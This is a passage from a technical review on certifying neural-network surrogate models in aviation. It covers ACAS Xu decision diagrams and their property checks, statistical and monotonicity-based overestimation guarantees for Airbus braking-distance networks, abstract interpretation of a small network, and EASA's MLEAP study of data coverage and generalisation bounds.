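The network times may be unreliable. The fastest run on the desktop took 9 nanoseconds, which is too short to evaluate a network with 13,000 parameters, so some runs probably did not evaluate one. Speed is also a weak reason to choose the diagrams, since the system has a second for each advisory. Even at 514 microseconds per evaluation, a network could handle 30 intruders with five likely positions each in under a tenth of a second.

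Certification depends more on the slowest time than on the average. A diagram should do well on this measure, because testing one advisory takes at most 32 questions. The long delays on the ordinary processors probably come from the operating system and memory access. On the FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure as a dedicated circuit, the time varied only between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds. But the circuit used more than 70% of the chip's 4 megabytes of block memory, so the five diagrams would not all fit at once.

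### The missing scores

Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams cannot handle several intruders, because they store only the winning advisory and not the scores. They say the diagrams work correctly for a single intruder, but even then ACAS Xu needs the scores to allow for sensor error.

Scores also matter in versions of ACAS X that interpolate between grid points. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) studies one such version, the one for crewed aircraft. Suppose "climb", "descend" and "level off" score 10, 0 and 6 at one grid point, and 0, 10 and 6 at the next. Halfway between, the scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the system chooses "level off", although it wins at neither grid point. A diagram that stored only the winning advisory at each grid point could not reproduce this choice.

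Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the lowest score would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. A multi-terminal diagram could store the score because it can end in any value instead of just "yes" or "no". *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) uses this type to represent controllers. But merging saves space only when many states lead to the same result. Each of the five advisories covers large regions of the table, whereas the scores can differ from one state to the next.

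Some of that space could come from inputs that do not matter. For inputs that never occur, Chakraborty and colleagues let the software assign whichever result makes the diagram smallest. In ACAS Xu, this could apply to the 92% of bit patterns that represent no state. Boniol and colleagues suggest a similar approach for regions where the advisory is always "clear of conflict", which a simple program could recognise first.

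### Certifying 1.5 million lines of code

The generated code for the five tables is about 1.5 million lines long. A typical line would test a single bit of an angle or a speed, so a reviewer could not trace it to a separate requirement, just as they could not for a single weight in a neural network. Structural coverage would be more informative than it is for a network, because different states follow different branches. But some branches probably exist only to reject invalid bit patterns. A test of every valid state would never run these branches, so the developers would have to explain them.

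It may be easier to store the diagrams as data and write a short program to follow them. DO-178C's category for data files would then apply, and the developer could verify all the resulting behaviour by testing every state.

To make diagrams more readable, Chakraborty and colleagues use conditions such as "the temperature is at most 20" instead of testing individual bits. In half of their test cases, the resulting diagram was no larger than an equivalent decision tree. Such conditions would make individual steps in an ACAS Xu diagram easier to understand, although nobody could read hundreds of thousands of them.

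### The tables break some of the properties

A diagram also makes it easy to check the table itself. Engineers build a second diagram for the states that a property covers and a third for the advisories it allows. They then combine the three diagrams to find any covered state where the table gives a forbidden advisory. If there is none, the property holds at every grid point.

Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from Katz and colleagues in this way. Six held on every table they applied to, and four failed on some tables. Each table in the results below is named after its previous advisory.

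| Property | Tables that break it | Earlier result on the networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score for clear of conflict when the intruder is distant and much slower | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Clear of conflict never has the worst score in the same region | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right | Proved on 1, false on 35 |
| 5. Strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left | Weak right, strong right | Proved on the only network checked |
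| 7. No strong turn when vertical separation is large | Weak left, weak right | Timed out on the only network checked |

The researchers looked up the counterexamples in the original tables and confirmed they were real. They concluded that several properties proved on the networks are false for the tables the networks were meant to reproduce.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Katz and colleagues defined property 5 for only one network, whose previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the corresponding table also satisfies it. The same is true of property 7, which they had not managed to prove. Property 2 had already failed on nearly all the networks.

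That leaves property 1, but it limits a score and the diagrams contain no scores. Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they adapted it. If they required the advisory to be clear of conflict, a violation could be reasonable, because the property covers intruders at least 55,948 feet away, and the ownship, flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, could cover that distance in 49 seconds.

The successful checks also have limits. Property 3 covers so little of the input range that only about two of a table's 90 million states would fall inside it if the grid points were evenly spaced. With so few states to check, a "valid" result is weak evidence about encounters that fall between them.

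The result is clearer for Property 8, which the table satisfies but the network violates. This fits Katz and colleagues' finding that the network differed from its table there.

### Whether the table or the property is the specification

If a table breaks a property that engineers expected to hold, either the table or the property could be wrong. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the "ground truth" should be the table or a higher-level description of what the system is supposed to do. The answer determines what a surrogate model must reproduce. For example, no network can both match the table exactly and satisfy property 5 after a weak right turn.

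The current standard favours the table. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) specifies the system as a set of algorithms, with a test suite and files of expected results. It lists a few optional modifications, but a manufacturer that uses them must provide its own safety case. EUROCAE states that "the algorithm function is correct" if the written description conflicts with what the algorithm does. An applicant who finds a bad entry in the table therefore cannot just correct it in the surrogate model and still claim to follow the standard.

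RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)* (2018), which covers crewed aircraft, is more flexible. Manufacturers must meet every requirement for working with other aircraft and equipment, but they can depart from requirements that stem from one particular implementation if they show that an alternative performs equally well. Under such a rule, an inexact network could qualify through evidence about collisions and alerts instead of a perfect match.

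Higher-level properties are still needed to find mistakes in the table. Jeannin and colleagues worked out mathematically where each advisory for crewed aircraft would be safe if both aircraft kept to straight paths and the pilot followed the advisory. They compared these regions with the table at 648.6 billion grid points. The table gave an unsafe advisory when a safe one was available at 2.3% of the points, assuming a three-second delay before the pilot responded.

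In one case, the ownship was climbing and would have passed safely through the intruder's altitude. The table's advisory was not to climb, and an immediate response to it put the aircraft on a collision course about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples may not be faults. The analysis assumes that the pilot follows the same advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can change it a second later. The designers also accept some risk to avoid nuisance alerts, so they would not want the table to satisfy every strict safety property. It makes more sense to use the properties to validate the table before it becomes the standard, and then use the table to verify the surrogate model. Violations found later should be reported to the standards committee.

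### Functions that are harder to compress exactly

ACAS Xu suits decision diagrams unusually well because it has a finite grid, few inputs and only five possible advisories, each covering large regions. A designer who needs only the winning advisory at each grid point has little reason to accept a neural network's errors or add a safety net to correct them.

Many other reference functions calculate quantities such as force or temperature. A 12-bit output can take 4,096 values, and its last few bits may change at almost every grid point, which leaves little to merge. Bryant also proved that diagrams for integer multiplication grow exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order of the questions. Physical simulations involve a great deal of multiplication, so their diagrams may also be large, although Bryant's result does not prove that they all are.

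Engineers would also have to round continuous inputs to a grid, as with a safety net, and the diagram would be exact only for the rounded function. Ten inputs with 40 values each give about 10¹⁶ combinations, which would take a computer more than 300 years to process at a million per second. For functions like these, engineers will usually have to accept some error in the surrogate model and provide evidence of how large it can be.

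## Airbus's braking-distance surrogate and statistical guarantees

Airbus has a simulation that calculates how much runway an aircraft needs to stop, but it is too computationally demanding to run on the aircraft's computer. The simulation's inputs are continuous, so engineers cannot check a surrogate model at every input as they could with the ACAS Xu tables. Researchers at Airbus and its partners in Toulouse have therefore tested the surrogate on random inputs to bound the probability of a dangerous error. They have also tried to prove that no dangerous error exists, which requires an assumption about the simulation.

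### Why only one direction of error is dangerous

The surrogate would form part of a system that warns pilots on approach when the runway is too short. Caterina Urban, a researcher at the French institute Inria, used a simplified version as the running example of a talk at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* (2025). Her network predicts the braking distance from six inputs: the aircraft's weight and speed, the temperature, the altitude, the wind and the slope of the runway. The system compares the predicted distance with the length of the runway and advises the crew to land or go around.

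Overestimating the braking distance is safer than underestimating it. Suppose the runway is 1,800 metres long. If the aircraft needs 1,900 metres to stop but the network predicts 1,700, the system gives no warning and the aircraft runs off the end. If the aircraft needs 1,700 metres but the network predicts 1,900, the crew goes around unnecessarily, which wastes fuel and time. For ACAS Xu, neither direction of error is consistently safer, because neither a left turn nor a right turn is always the cautious choice.

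Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, therefore define safety as overestimation. If f is the reference function, f̂ the surrogate and X a random input, the surrogate is (1 − ε)-safe when

P(f̂(X) ≥ f(X)) ≥ 1 − ε

A program that always predicted ten kilometres would meet this definition perfectly, so accuracy still matters.

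### How many samples a small probability needs

The simplest evidence is a set of n random inputs on which the surrogate never underestimates. If its true probability of underestimating were ε or more, the chance of n clean results in a row would be at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

To keep this chance below some small number δ, engineers need

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.

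| Probability of underestimation to rule out (ε) | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 20,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.07 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 207 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 20.7 billion |

Raising the confidence, 1 − δ, from 95% to 99.9999999% takes only seven times as many samples, while every tenfold cut in ε takes ten times as many. Because δ is the chance of having drawn a misleadingly good set of samples, reducing it does not make the surrogate itself more reliable.

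Ducoffe and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which also applies when the surrogate fails on some samples. The bound is the observed share of failures plus a term that shrinks as the sample size n grows.

### Shifting the output upward

An ordinary network trained with mean squared error would fail this test because its estimates are too low about half the time. In *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), a network trained this way underestimated the braking distance on 55% of test inputs.

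To correct for underestimates, engineers add a constant to every prediction. They choose the constant by running the trained network on a separate set of inputs, called the calibration set, and finding its largest underestimate. If this is 40 metres, adding 40 metres to every output means the network no longer underestimates braking distance on any calibration input.

They cannot then apply Bernstein's inequality as if nothing had happened, because they chose the shift by looking at the same samples that they want to use as evidence. Ducoffe and colleagues solved this with a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once, including one chosen afterwards. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, restates the result for surrogates that must err downward. Turned round for braking distance, with t* as the smallest shift that removes every underestimate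 from the calibration set, it becomes

P(f̂(X) + t* < f(X)) ≤ (C/n) ln(n/δ)

where C is a constant below 6. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. It assumes that the n calibration inputs are independent random draws from the same distribution as X, and that the network did not learn from them. It assumes nothing about the network or the simulation.

For this shift, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Let q be the size of underestimate that only a fraction ε of inputs reach. The shifted network can fail more often than ε only if all n calibration inputs had underestimates smaller than q, and the chance of that is again at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The sample sizes in the table therefore apply to the shifted network too. The general theorem is still useful to an engineer who prefers a smaller shift and accepts a few known failures.

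One of Bousquet's criticisms is that the theorem probably needs more samples than industry can afford. Bousquet, who works at the French electricity company EDF, calculates that it needs about 8,280 samples to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%. The simpler argument needs 459 samples to show the same thing.

Bousquet also used shifted networks to estimate the probability of a rare failure in a made-up function for which the true probability is known. The estimates were supposed to be upper limits, but they were too low in 8% to 34% of trials. The results were worst for a failure with a probability of one in a thousand. However, the networks had only 50 training examples per input variable, too few for either argument to guarantee anything useful about a failure that rare.

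### What the shift cost in accuracy

Ducoffe reports an experiment with 544,000 samples for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for testing. Before the shift, the ordinary network had a mean squared error of 5.3. A network trained with an asymmetric loss, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates, had an error of 5.7 and still underestimated on 53% of inputs.

The shift removed nearly all the underestimates but made the predictions less accurate. A single large underestimate is enough to raise every prediction, so a network that is accurate on average may still need a large shift. The researchers therefore added an estimate of the shift to the training loss to penalize large underestimates. After shifting, the network trained this way had a mean squared error of 94, compared with 112 and 142 for the others. Even for this network, the shift raised the root-mean-square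 error from about 2.3 to 9.7.

On the test set, the shifted networks underestimated the braking distance on at most 1 in 100,000 inputs, or at most one of the 181,000. The guaranteed upper bound on this rate was higher, at 4 in 10,000 with δ = 10⁻⁹. The simpler argument would have given a bound of about 1.1 in 10,000 from the same calibration set.

None of these figures bounds the size of the remaining underestimates, so the error on an input that the calibration set missed could be one metre or 500 metres.

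### Which landings the samples represent

The guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Engineers can sample uniformly over the whole input range or take samples from real flights. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities require the tested domain to be wider than the aircraft's operating domain, and that one surrogate may have to serve several such domains. A wider domain covers every operating condition but puts fewer samples in the conditions an airline actually meets.

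This effect is large with six inputs. The region where all six are in the top tenth of their ranges makes up a millionth of the domain, so 181,000 evenly spread samples would probably all miss it. A surrogate could underestimate the braking distance for every input there and still pass. An airline whose heaviest aircraft land fast at a hot, high airport might have landings in that region every day.

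If real landings are at most M times as concentrated as the samples anywhere in the input space, the probability of underestimation in service is at most Mε. With ε at 4 in 10,000, the bound is useless when M is 2,500 or more, because it is then at least 1. An airline whose landings are spread evenly over a quarter of the range of each of the six inputs has an M of 4⁶ = 4,096.

Researchers have proposed ways to allow for such differences. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) observes which neurons are active during operation and reshapes the original test set to match. This requires no new correct answers, but it needs operating data, which an applicant lacks before approval. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses a statistical method designed to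 keep its guarantee when real behaviour differs from the simulator's. For a new aircraft, someone would still have to justify how large a difference to allow for.

### From one prediction to a flight hour

The safety assessment uses probabilities per flight hour, whereas ε is a probability per query. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

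1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ Kpt

At the guaranteed figure of 4 in 10,000, a surrogate that makes one prediction per landing could underestimate the braking distance on up to one landing in 2,500. If it made a prediction every second for the last two minutes, the limit would rise to 120 × 0.0004, or 4.8% of landings. The true figure would probably be much lower, because the inputs hardly change from one second to the next and the predictions would tend to be right or wrong together. An underestimate leads to an overrun only if the runway's length falls between the predicted and true distances. An applicant would need evidence on both points to turn ε into a rate per flight hour.

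Butler and Finelli, of NASA, wrote about software in general. They considered a program that receives ten inputs a second, as a flight control system does, and must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Such a program may fail on no more than 2.78 inputs in 10¹⁵. Testers working in real time would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for a failure at that rate, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

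Correcting faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six experimental programs and calculated that finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take at least 45,000 years in each case.

They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years fall to 32 years at one input an hour and to about 16 months at one a day. They doubt this would help in practice, partly because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to run and partly because testers have to work out whether each answer is right.

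A braking-distance surrogate fits the exception better than most software because it may need only a few predictions per flight, and the reference function supplies the right answers automatically. If the simulation took one second per landing, 1,000 computers could run three billion landings in 35 days. An applicant could therefore demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion per query, but only for the input distribution the engineers chose, because nobody can draw three billion samples from the landings an aircraft will actually make.

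Other researchers also disagree about how much such figures can establish. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that if they merely follow a standard in such a case, they may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that quantification is unlikely to be practical for all software.

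### Overestimating everywhere

Engineers can avoid the question of distribution if they know the reference function is monotonic, meaning that its output never falls when an input rises. For example, a faster aircraft needs at least as much runway as a slower one, other things being equal. For an input that shortens the distance, such as a headwind, they reverse its sign.

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, use this to cover the gaps between samples. Suppose an aircraft needs 1,300 metres at 120 knots and 1,500 metres at 130 knots. The researchers train a network whose output also never falls with speed, and they require it to predict at least 1,500 metres at 120 knots. It must then predict at least 1,500 everywhere between 120 and 130 knots, where the true distance is never more than 1,500. With several inputs, they divide the domain into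 boxes and require that

network's output at the lowest corner ≥ simulation's output at the highest corner

for every box. After training, they check this inequality at each corner. If it holds, the network overestimates on the whole domain.

A network is guaranteed to be monotonic if its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. These conditions restrict what it can learn. With ReLU, it can represent only convex functions, so Gauffriau and colleagues used an S-shaped activation function instead. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also describes networks with non-negative weights as limited and proposes a more flexible design.

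Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs. They do not name the simulation, but Ducoffe presents the same results in her talk on braking distance.

| Network | Typical (root-mean-square) error | Test inputs overestimated | Proof of overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary, trained on the true output plus 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
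| Monotonic, regular grid of boxes | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Monotonic, boxes adapted to the data | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

Compared with a roughly fourfold increase from the statistical shift, the proof made the error about 90 times as large, mostly because of the size of the boxes. The simulation's output differed by 263 on average between the lowest and highest corners of a box, and the network has to overestimate by at least that much at the lowest corner. A regular grid of 150,000 points in six dimensions has only about seven values per input. Halving the spacing would take 64 times as many points, or nearly ten million.

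Gauffriau and colleagues consider the results acceptable for their application, in which the aircraft takes an action only when the output is below a threshold. With the surrogate, the aircraft takes the action less often, but only when doing so is safe. The network stores about 17,000 numbers, roughly a tenth as many as the grid.

Ducoffe describes a way to tighten the guarantee without forcing the network to be monotonic. A verifier calculates limits on the network's output within each box, and engineers compare these with the simulation's values at the corners. If the limits are too loose, the verifier divides the box further without new simulation runs. Few exact verifiers support S-shaped activation functions, but such methods work with softsign, an S-shaped function that engineers already use widely in SCADE, a tool for developing embedded software.

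All of this depends on the simulation being monotonic. An applicant would have to justify that from the physics or from the simulation's code, because samples alone cannot prove it.

### Properties that compare two predictions

Monotonicity is also a useful requirement on the surrogate itself. A network could overestimate the braking distance everywhere and still predict 1,600 metres on a wet runway but 1,700 metres for the same landing on a dry one, which would be hard for a pilot to trust. Finding this fault requires comparing the two predictions, because 1,600 metres looks reasonable on its own.

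Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a hypersafety property. One run of a program is enough to break an ordinary safety property, such as "the output never exceeds 2,500", but breaking a hypersafety property takes at least two runs. For a wet runway, the property is

f̂(x, wet) ≥ f̂(x, dry) for every x

where x stands for all the other inputs.

*Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot et al., 2022) uses a mixed-integer linear programming solver to check monotonicity. The method also handles discrete inputs, which may include a runway's condition. If monotonicity fails anywhere, the method calculates lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where it fails, and further computation tightens these bounds. Ducoffe says the analysis of the braking-distance network took less than ten hours on a laptop. *Certification of avionic software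 based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau et al., 2024) presents the result as evidence that could support certification.

Knowing where the network is non-monotonic is more useful to an applicant than knowing only that monotonicity fails somewhere. Engineers could exclude the non-monotonic region, retrain the network there or show that the drop in predicted distance is too small to matter. But the region's share of the input space has the same weakness as ε, because a region with a tiny volume may contain many real landings.

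### Urban's analysis of a small braking network

Urban uses abstract interpretation, a method that engineers already apply to conventional flight software. Like the bounding methods that work on the ACAS Xu networks, it calculates limits guaranteed to contain the true values. If the limits are too loose to prove a property, it raises an alarm, which may be false.

Urban's network has 12 hidden neurons and two output scores, one for landing and one for going around. The landing score is the runway length minus the predicted distance, and the go-around score is the negative of that. Urban set the runway length to 2,500 and used four approximations to try to prove that the landing score is always higher.

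| Approximation | Landing score minus go-around score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes: a range for each neuron | −6,171 to 5,000 | Alarm |
| Symbolic: a range and a formula | −6,171 to 5,000 | Alarm |
| DeepPoly: straight lines above and below each neuron's output | −1,425 to 9,072 | Alarm |
| Symbolic and DeepPoly together | 670 to 5,000 | Proved |

The alarms were all false. Intersecting only the final symbolic and DeepPoly ranges would give −1,425 to 5,000, which would still raise an alarm. The combination succeeds because it keeps the tighter limits at every neuron and passes them to the next layer, so small improvements accumulate.

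The difference between the scores is twice the spare runway, so the proof shows that the predicted distance never exceeds 2,165. With Urban's weights, the network predicts about 1,864 at one of the most demanding inputs, so this limit is at most 16% above the network's highest prediction.

For hypersafety, Urban set the runway length to 1,864 and asked whether a change in altitude alone could ever change the advice. More generally, this kind of property requires that

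η(x) = η(x′) ⇒ ρ(f̂(x)) = ρ(f̂(x′))

where η(x) is the input with the altitude removed and ρ is the final advice. The analysis divides the other five inputs into regions and leaves the altitude free. If the advice is the same throughout a region, that region is safe. Otherwise, the analysis works backwards from each piece of advice to the inputs that could produce it, and checks whether two of them differ only in altitude.

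It found such a pair, with weight, temperature, speed and wind at the top of their ranges and slope at the bottom. The predicted distance was about 1,656 at the lowest altitude and 1,864.2 at the highest, which was just too long for the runway.

The model may be behaving correctly in this counterexample. In thin air, an aircraft flies faster over the ground at the same indicated airspeed, so it needs more runway at a high airport. A property that forbids a shorter braking distance at higher altitude would then make more sense than one that forbids any effect of altitude. As with ACAS Xu, engineers have to decide whether the model or the property is wrong.

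With coarse regions, the analysis could settle 47% of the input space using boxes and 91% using the combination. With regions half as wide, DeepPoly and the combination both settled all of it in less than three seconds, while boxes took up to 65 seconds and settled 84%. These times are for a toy model, whereas surrogates in industry have about 50,000 parameters, according to Ducoffe.

### Stability with more inputs

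A surrogate that errs on the safe side can still change its output too much when its input changes slightly. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, tested this on a different Airbus surrogate, with 216 inputs and 81 outputs, which predicts stresses in an aircraft from the loads on it for maintenance planning. For each of 1,000 test points, a pipeline of tools searched for a nearby input that would push an output outside its permitted band, and then tried to prove that none existed.

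The network was unstable at about 45% of the points. A simple search for counterexamples found every unstable point, so the more computationally demanding exact solver was needed only to confirm that some of the other points were stable. Most outputs were stable when considered individually, and the instability came from about 40% of the outputs. Training separate networks for five of the worst outputs, with the verifier's bounds included in the loss, reduced the share of successful attacks by only 5–10%.

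## EASA's MLEAP study of data coverage and generalisation

Evidence from test inputs, such as Airbus's 181,000 simulated landings, is only as good as the choice of inputs. EASA commissioned a project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to find out how an applicant could show that a data set is sufficient and that a model trained on it will work on new inputs. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of about 1.46 million euros. The contractors were Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology laboratory; and Numalis, which sells tools for analysing neural networks. They set out their findings in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), which Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarise in *MLEAP*. The findings are the contractors' own and do not commit EASA.

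The team tried its methods on three applications: speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and neural networks that replace the ACAS Xu tables. Only the last involves a surrogate model.

### Completeness and representativeness

The project took its two main definitions from EASA's concept paper on machine learning. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, so completeness is another name for data coverage. It is representative if its key characteristics are distributed like those of the inputs the system will receive.

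These aims can conflict. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 brings two aircraft within 1,000 feet of each other. A representative set of 100,000 encounters would contain about ten of these, too few for a model to learn from. Developers can add thousands more, but the set is then no longer representative. Galibert and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable, because a model learns rare cases properly only if developers over-represent them in the data.

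Developers of a surrogate model can largely avoid the trade-off by using two data sets. They can use a complete grid to train the model and check its agreement with the reference function, and a representative sample to see how often the remaining errors would matter in service. Julian and colleagues took this approach with ACAS Xu in 2016.

Test data should also be independent of training data. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) proposes a separate certification data set for a network that detects aircraft in camera images. Ideally an outside party would collect this data, and at minimum it should come from different flights than the training data. For a surrogate model, engineers can generate independent test data by running the reference function on new inputs, which takes only computing time.

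### Writing the operational design domain

Judging whether a dataset is complete requires a precise statement of what it should cover. Under EASA's definition, an operational design domain lists the operating parameters with a range and a distribution for each, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. A rare value of one parameter is an edge case, a rare combination of two or more is a corner case, and a value outside any parameter's range is an outlier.

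For ACAS Xu, the EASA report contains the following domain:

| Parameter | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | −π to π radians |
| Relative heading of the intruder | −π to π radians |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | Nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
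| Previous advisory | Five values |

The last two rows divide the domain into 45 parts, one for each network, and developers have to check that the parts together make up the whole domain. The table gives ranges but no distributions, although the definition requires both.

The data the team analysed do not fit this domain. They contain distances of up to 185,318 feet, ownship speeds as low as 50 feet per second and a tenth time value. Up to a quarter of the states lie beyond the stated distance limit. The limits match the public neural networks, which came from an early prototype, while the data come from the tables in the later standard. An applicant with such a mismatch would have to correct the domain or the data before claiming that the data were complete.

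EASA does not prescribe a method for writing the domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, propose five steps:

1. Describe the users, their tasks and the system's limitations.
2. Describe the conditions in which the whole system will operate, known as the operational domain.
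3. Break the system down into functions, to establish what the machine-learning part has to do.
4. Derive the operational design domain for that part, and trace its parameters to the operational domain where possible.
5. Use the result to choose the network's inputs and architecture.

For example, if the operational domain included intruders flying at up to 600 knots, the fourth step would give an input range of 0 to 1,013 feet per second. The table's limit of 1,200 would then need an explanation.

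Werner and colleagues applied the method to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. They report that the resulting domain is more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. The added detail helps a reviewer find omissions, but it does not prove that there are none. Werner and colleagues also note that their method meets only some of EASA's objectives, so it cannot support a complete assurance case.

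### What the coverage measures showed

Among other methods, the MLEAP team tried principal component analysis. It replaces the original variables with combinations of them, ordered by how much of the data's variation each captures. Engineers can plot the first two combinations and look for holes, which may indicate missing data. According to the EASA report, the team expected an even cloud of points for ACAS Xu because the tables were supposed to be complete. Instead, the points formed vertical lines with gaps between them, and the first combination captured practically all the variation.

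The team called the result inconclusive and suspected that the gaps arose because each variable takes only a few values. Differences in units probably explain the rest. The distances have a standard deviation of 44,918 feet, compared with about 390 feet per second for the speeds and 1.9 radians for the angles. Without rescaling, distance accounts for more than 99.9% of the variables' combined variance, and the plot shows little else. The team had not yet checked the scaling when it moved on to other methods.

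The researchers also tried a representativeness checklist that BSA, a software trade group, had written to help developers find bias in AI. They sorted the states into classes by distance and compared the number in each class.

| Distance to the intruder | Class | Share of states |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 feet | Extreme risk | 2.56% |
| 501 to 1,000 feet | High risk | 2.56% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 feet | Average risk | 0% |
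| Over 2,000 feet | Safe | 94.87% |

The MLEAP researchers concluded in the EASA report that the classes they had chosen were unsuitable, but the counts are still useful. The data have 39 distances, each accounting for 2.56% of the states, so the counts imply that the grid has one distance of up to 500 feet, one between 501 and 1,000, and none between 1,001 and 2,000. This leaves a gap at close range, where Damour and colleagues found their networks least accurate.

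The percentages don't measure representativeness, because they depend on how the designers spaced the grid rather than on how often aircraft meet at each distance. The data also lost marks on the checklist for including intruders with a speed of zero, which is below stalling speed, even though the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from zero. The researchers present these results as a demonstration of the method, not as an assessment of the data.

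Other methods suited the photographs better. The team had only 37 images of lightning damage, and principal component analysis showed that they were thinly scattered over a wide area. Galibert and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested measures completeness or representativeness directly. Experts have to interpret the results, and an applicant should combine several methods. The lack of a direct measure is a serious obstacle for photographs, since nobody can list every picture a camera might take. For a surrogate model with a few numerical inputs, a short program can list the required grid points and report any that are missing.

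### Bounds from learning theory

Even a good data set does not determine how a trained model will behave on new inputs. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's average error on new inputs and its average error on the training data. Learning theory provides upper limits on this gap, called generalisation bounds.

In one of the simplest, training selects one of k possible networks using n independent random examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

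true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln k + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The limit holds for all k networks at once, so it applies to whichever one training selects. The cost is that it grows with the number of networks that training could have selected. A public ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters of 32 bits each. This allows up to 2⁴²⁵⁷⁶⁰ different networks, and ln k is about 295,000. The formula then gives these margins:

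| Parameters | Training examples | Margin added to the training error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13,305 | 100,000 | 121 percentage points |
| 13,305 | 10 million | 12 percentage points |
| 13,305 | 1.5 billion | 1 percentage point |
| 10 million | 10 million | 333 percentage points |

An error rate can never exceed 100%, so the first and last margins are useless. Researchers call such bounds vacuous.

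The MLEAP team tested more refined bounds, first on a standard set of small clothing images and then on the three aviation applications, and found a similar pattern. It reported that the bounds were tight for relatively small networks and vacuous for deep ones. For ACAS Xu, the bounds put the average prediction error over the full domain below a few per cent. Bounds calculated before training were looser than those calculated afterwards. The team also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights can be misleading, because they get worse as generalisation improves.

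The researchers acknowledge that a low average error is not enough for ACAS Xu, because a small error can still reverse the order of two close scores. An average also does not show where the errors are. In addition, the theory assumes that examples are drawn at random, whereas these lie on a regular grid.

The team tried to improve generalisation by correcting an imbalance in the training data, in which "clear of conflict" is far more common than any turn. It added examples of the other advisories and, separately, changed the weight given to "clear of conflict" states in training. Neither change clearly helped. In the end, the team treated a generalisation guarantee as secondary for ACAS Xu because the network's task is to reproduce a known table. This reasoning does not cover inputs between the table's grid points.

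### Coverage as grid density

Engineers can run a reference function at any input they choose, so they can make the data as dense as they need. They can work out the required density from how quickly the reference function and its neural-network surrogate change.

Let f be the reference function, f̂ the surrogate model and h the step between grid points. Suppose the two functions differ by at most E at every grid point. Suppose also that the surrogate's output changes by at most L₁ for each unit of input, and the reference function's by at most L₂. Any input x is within h/2 of some grid point g. Going from f̂(x) to f(x) by way of g gives three differences:

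|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f̂(x) − f̂(g)| + |f̂(g) − f(g)| + |f(g) − f(x)|

The first is at most L₁h/2, the second at most E and the third at most L₂h/2. Therefore

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ E + (L₁ + L₂)h/2

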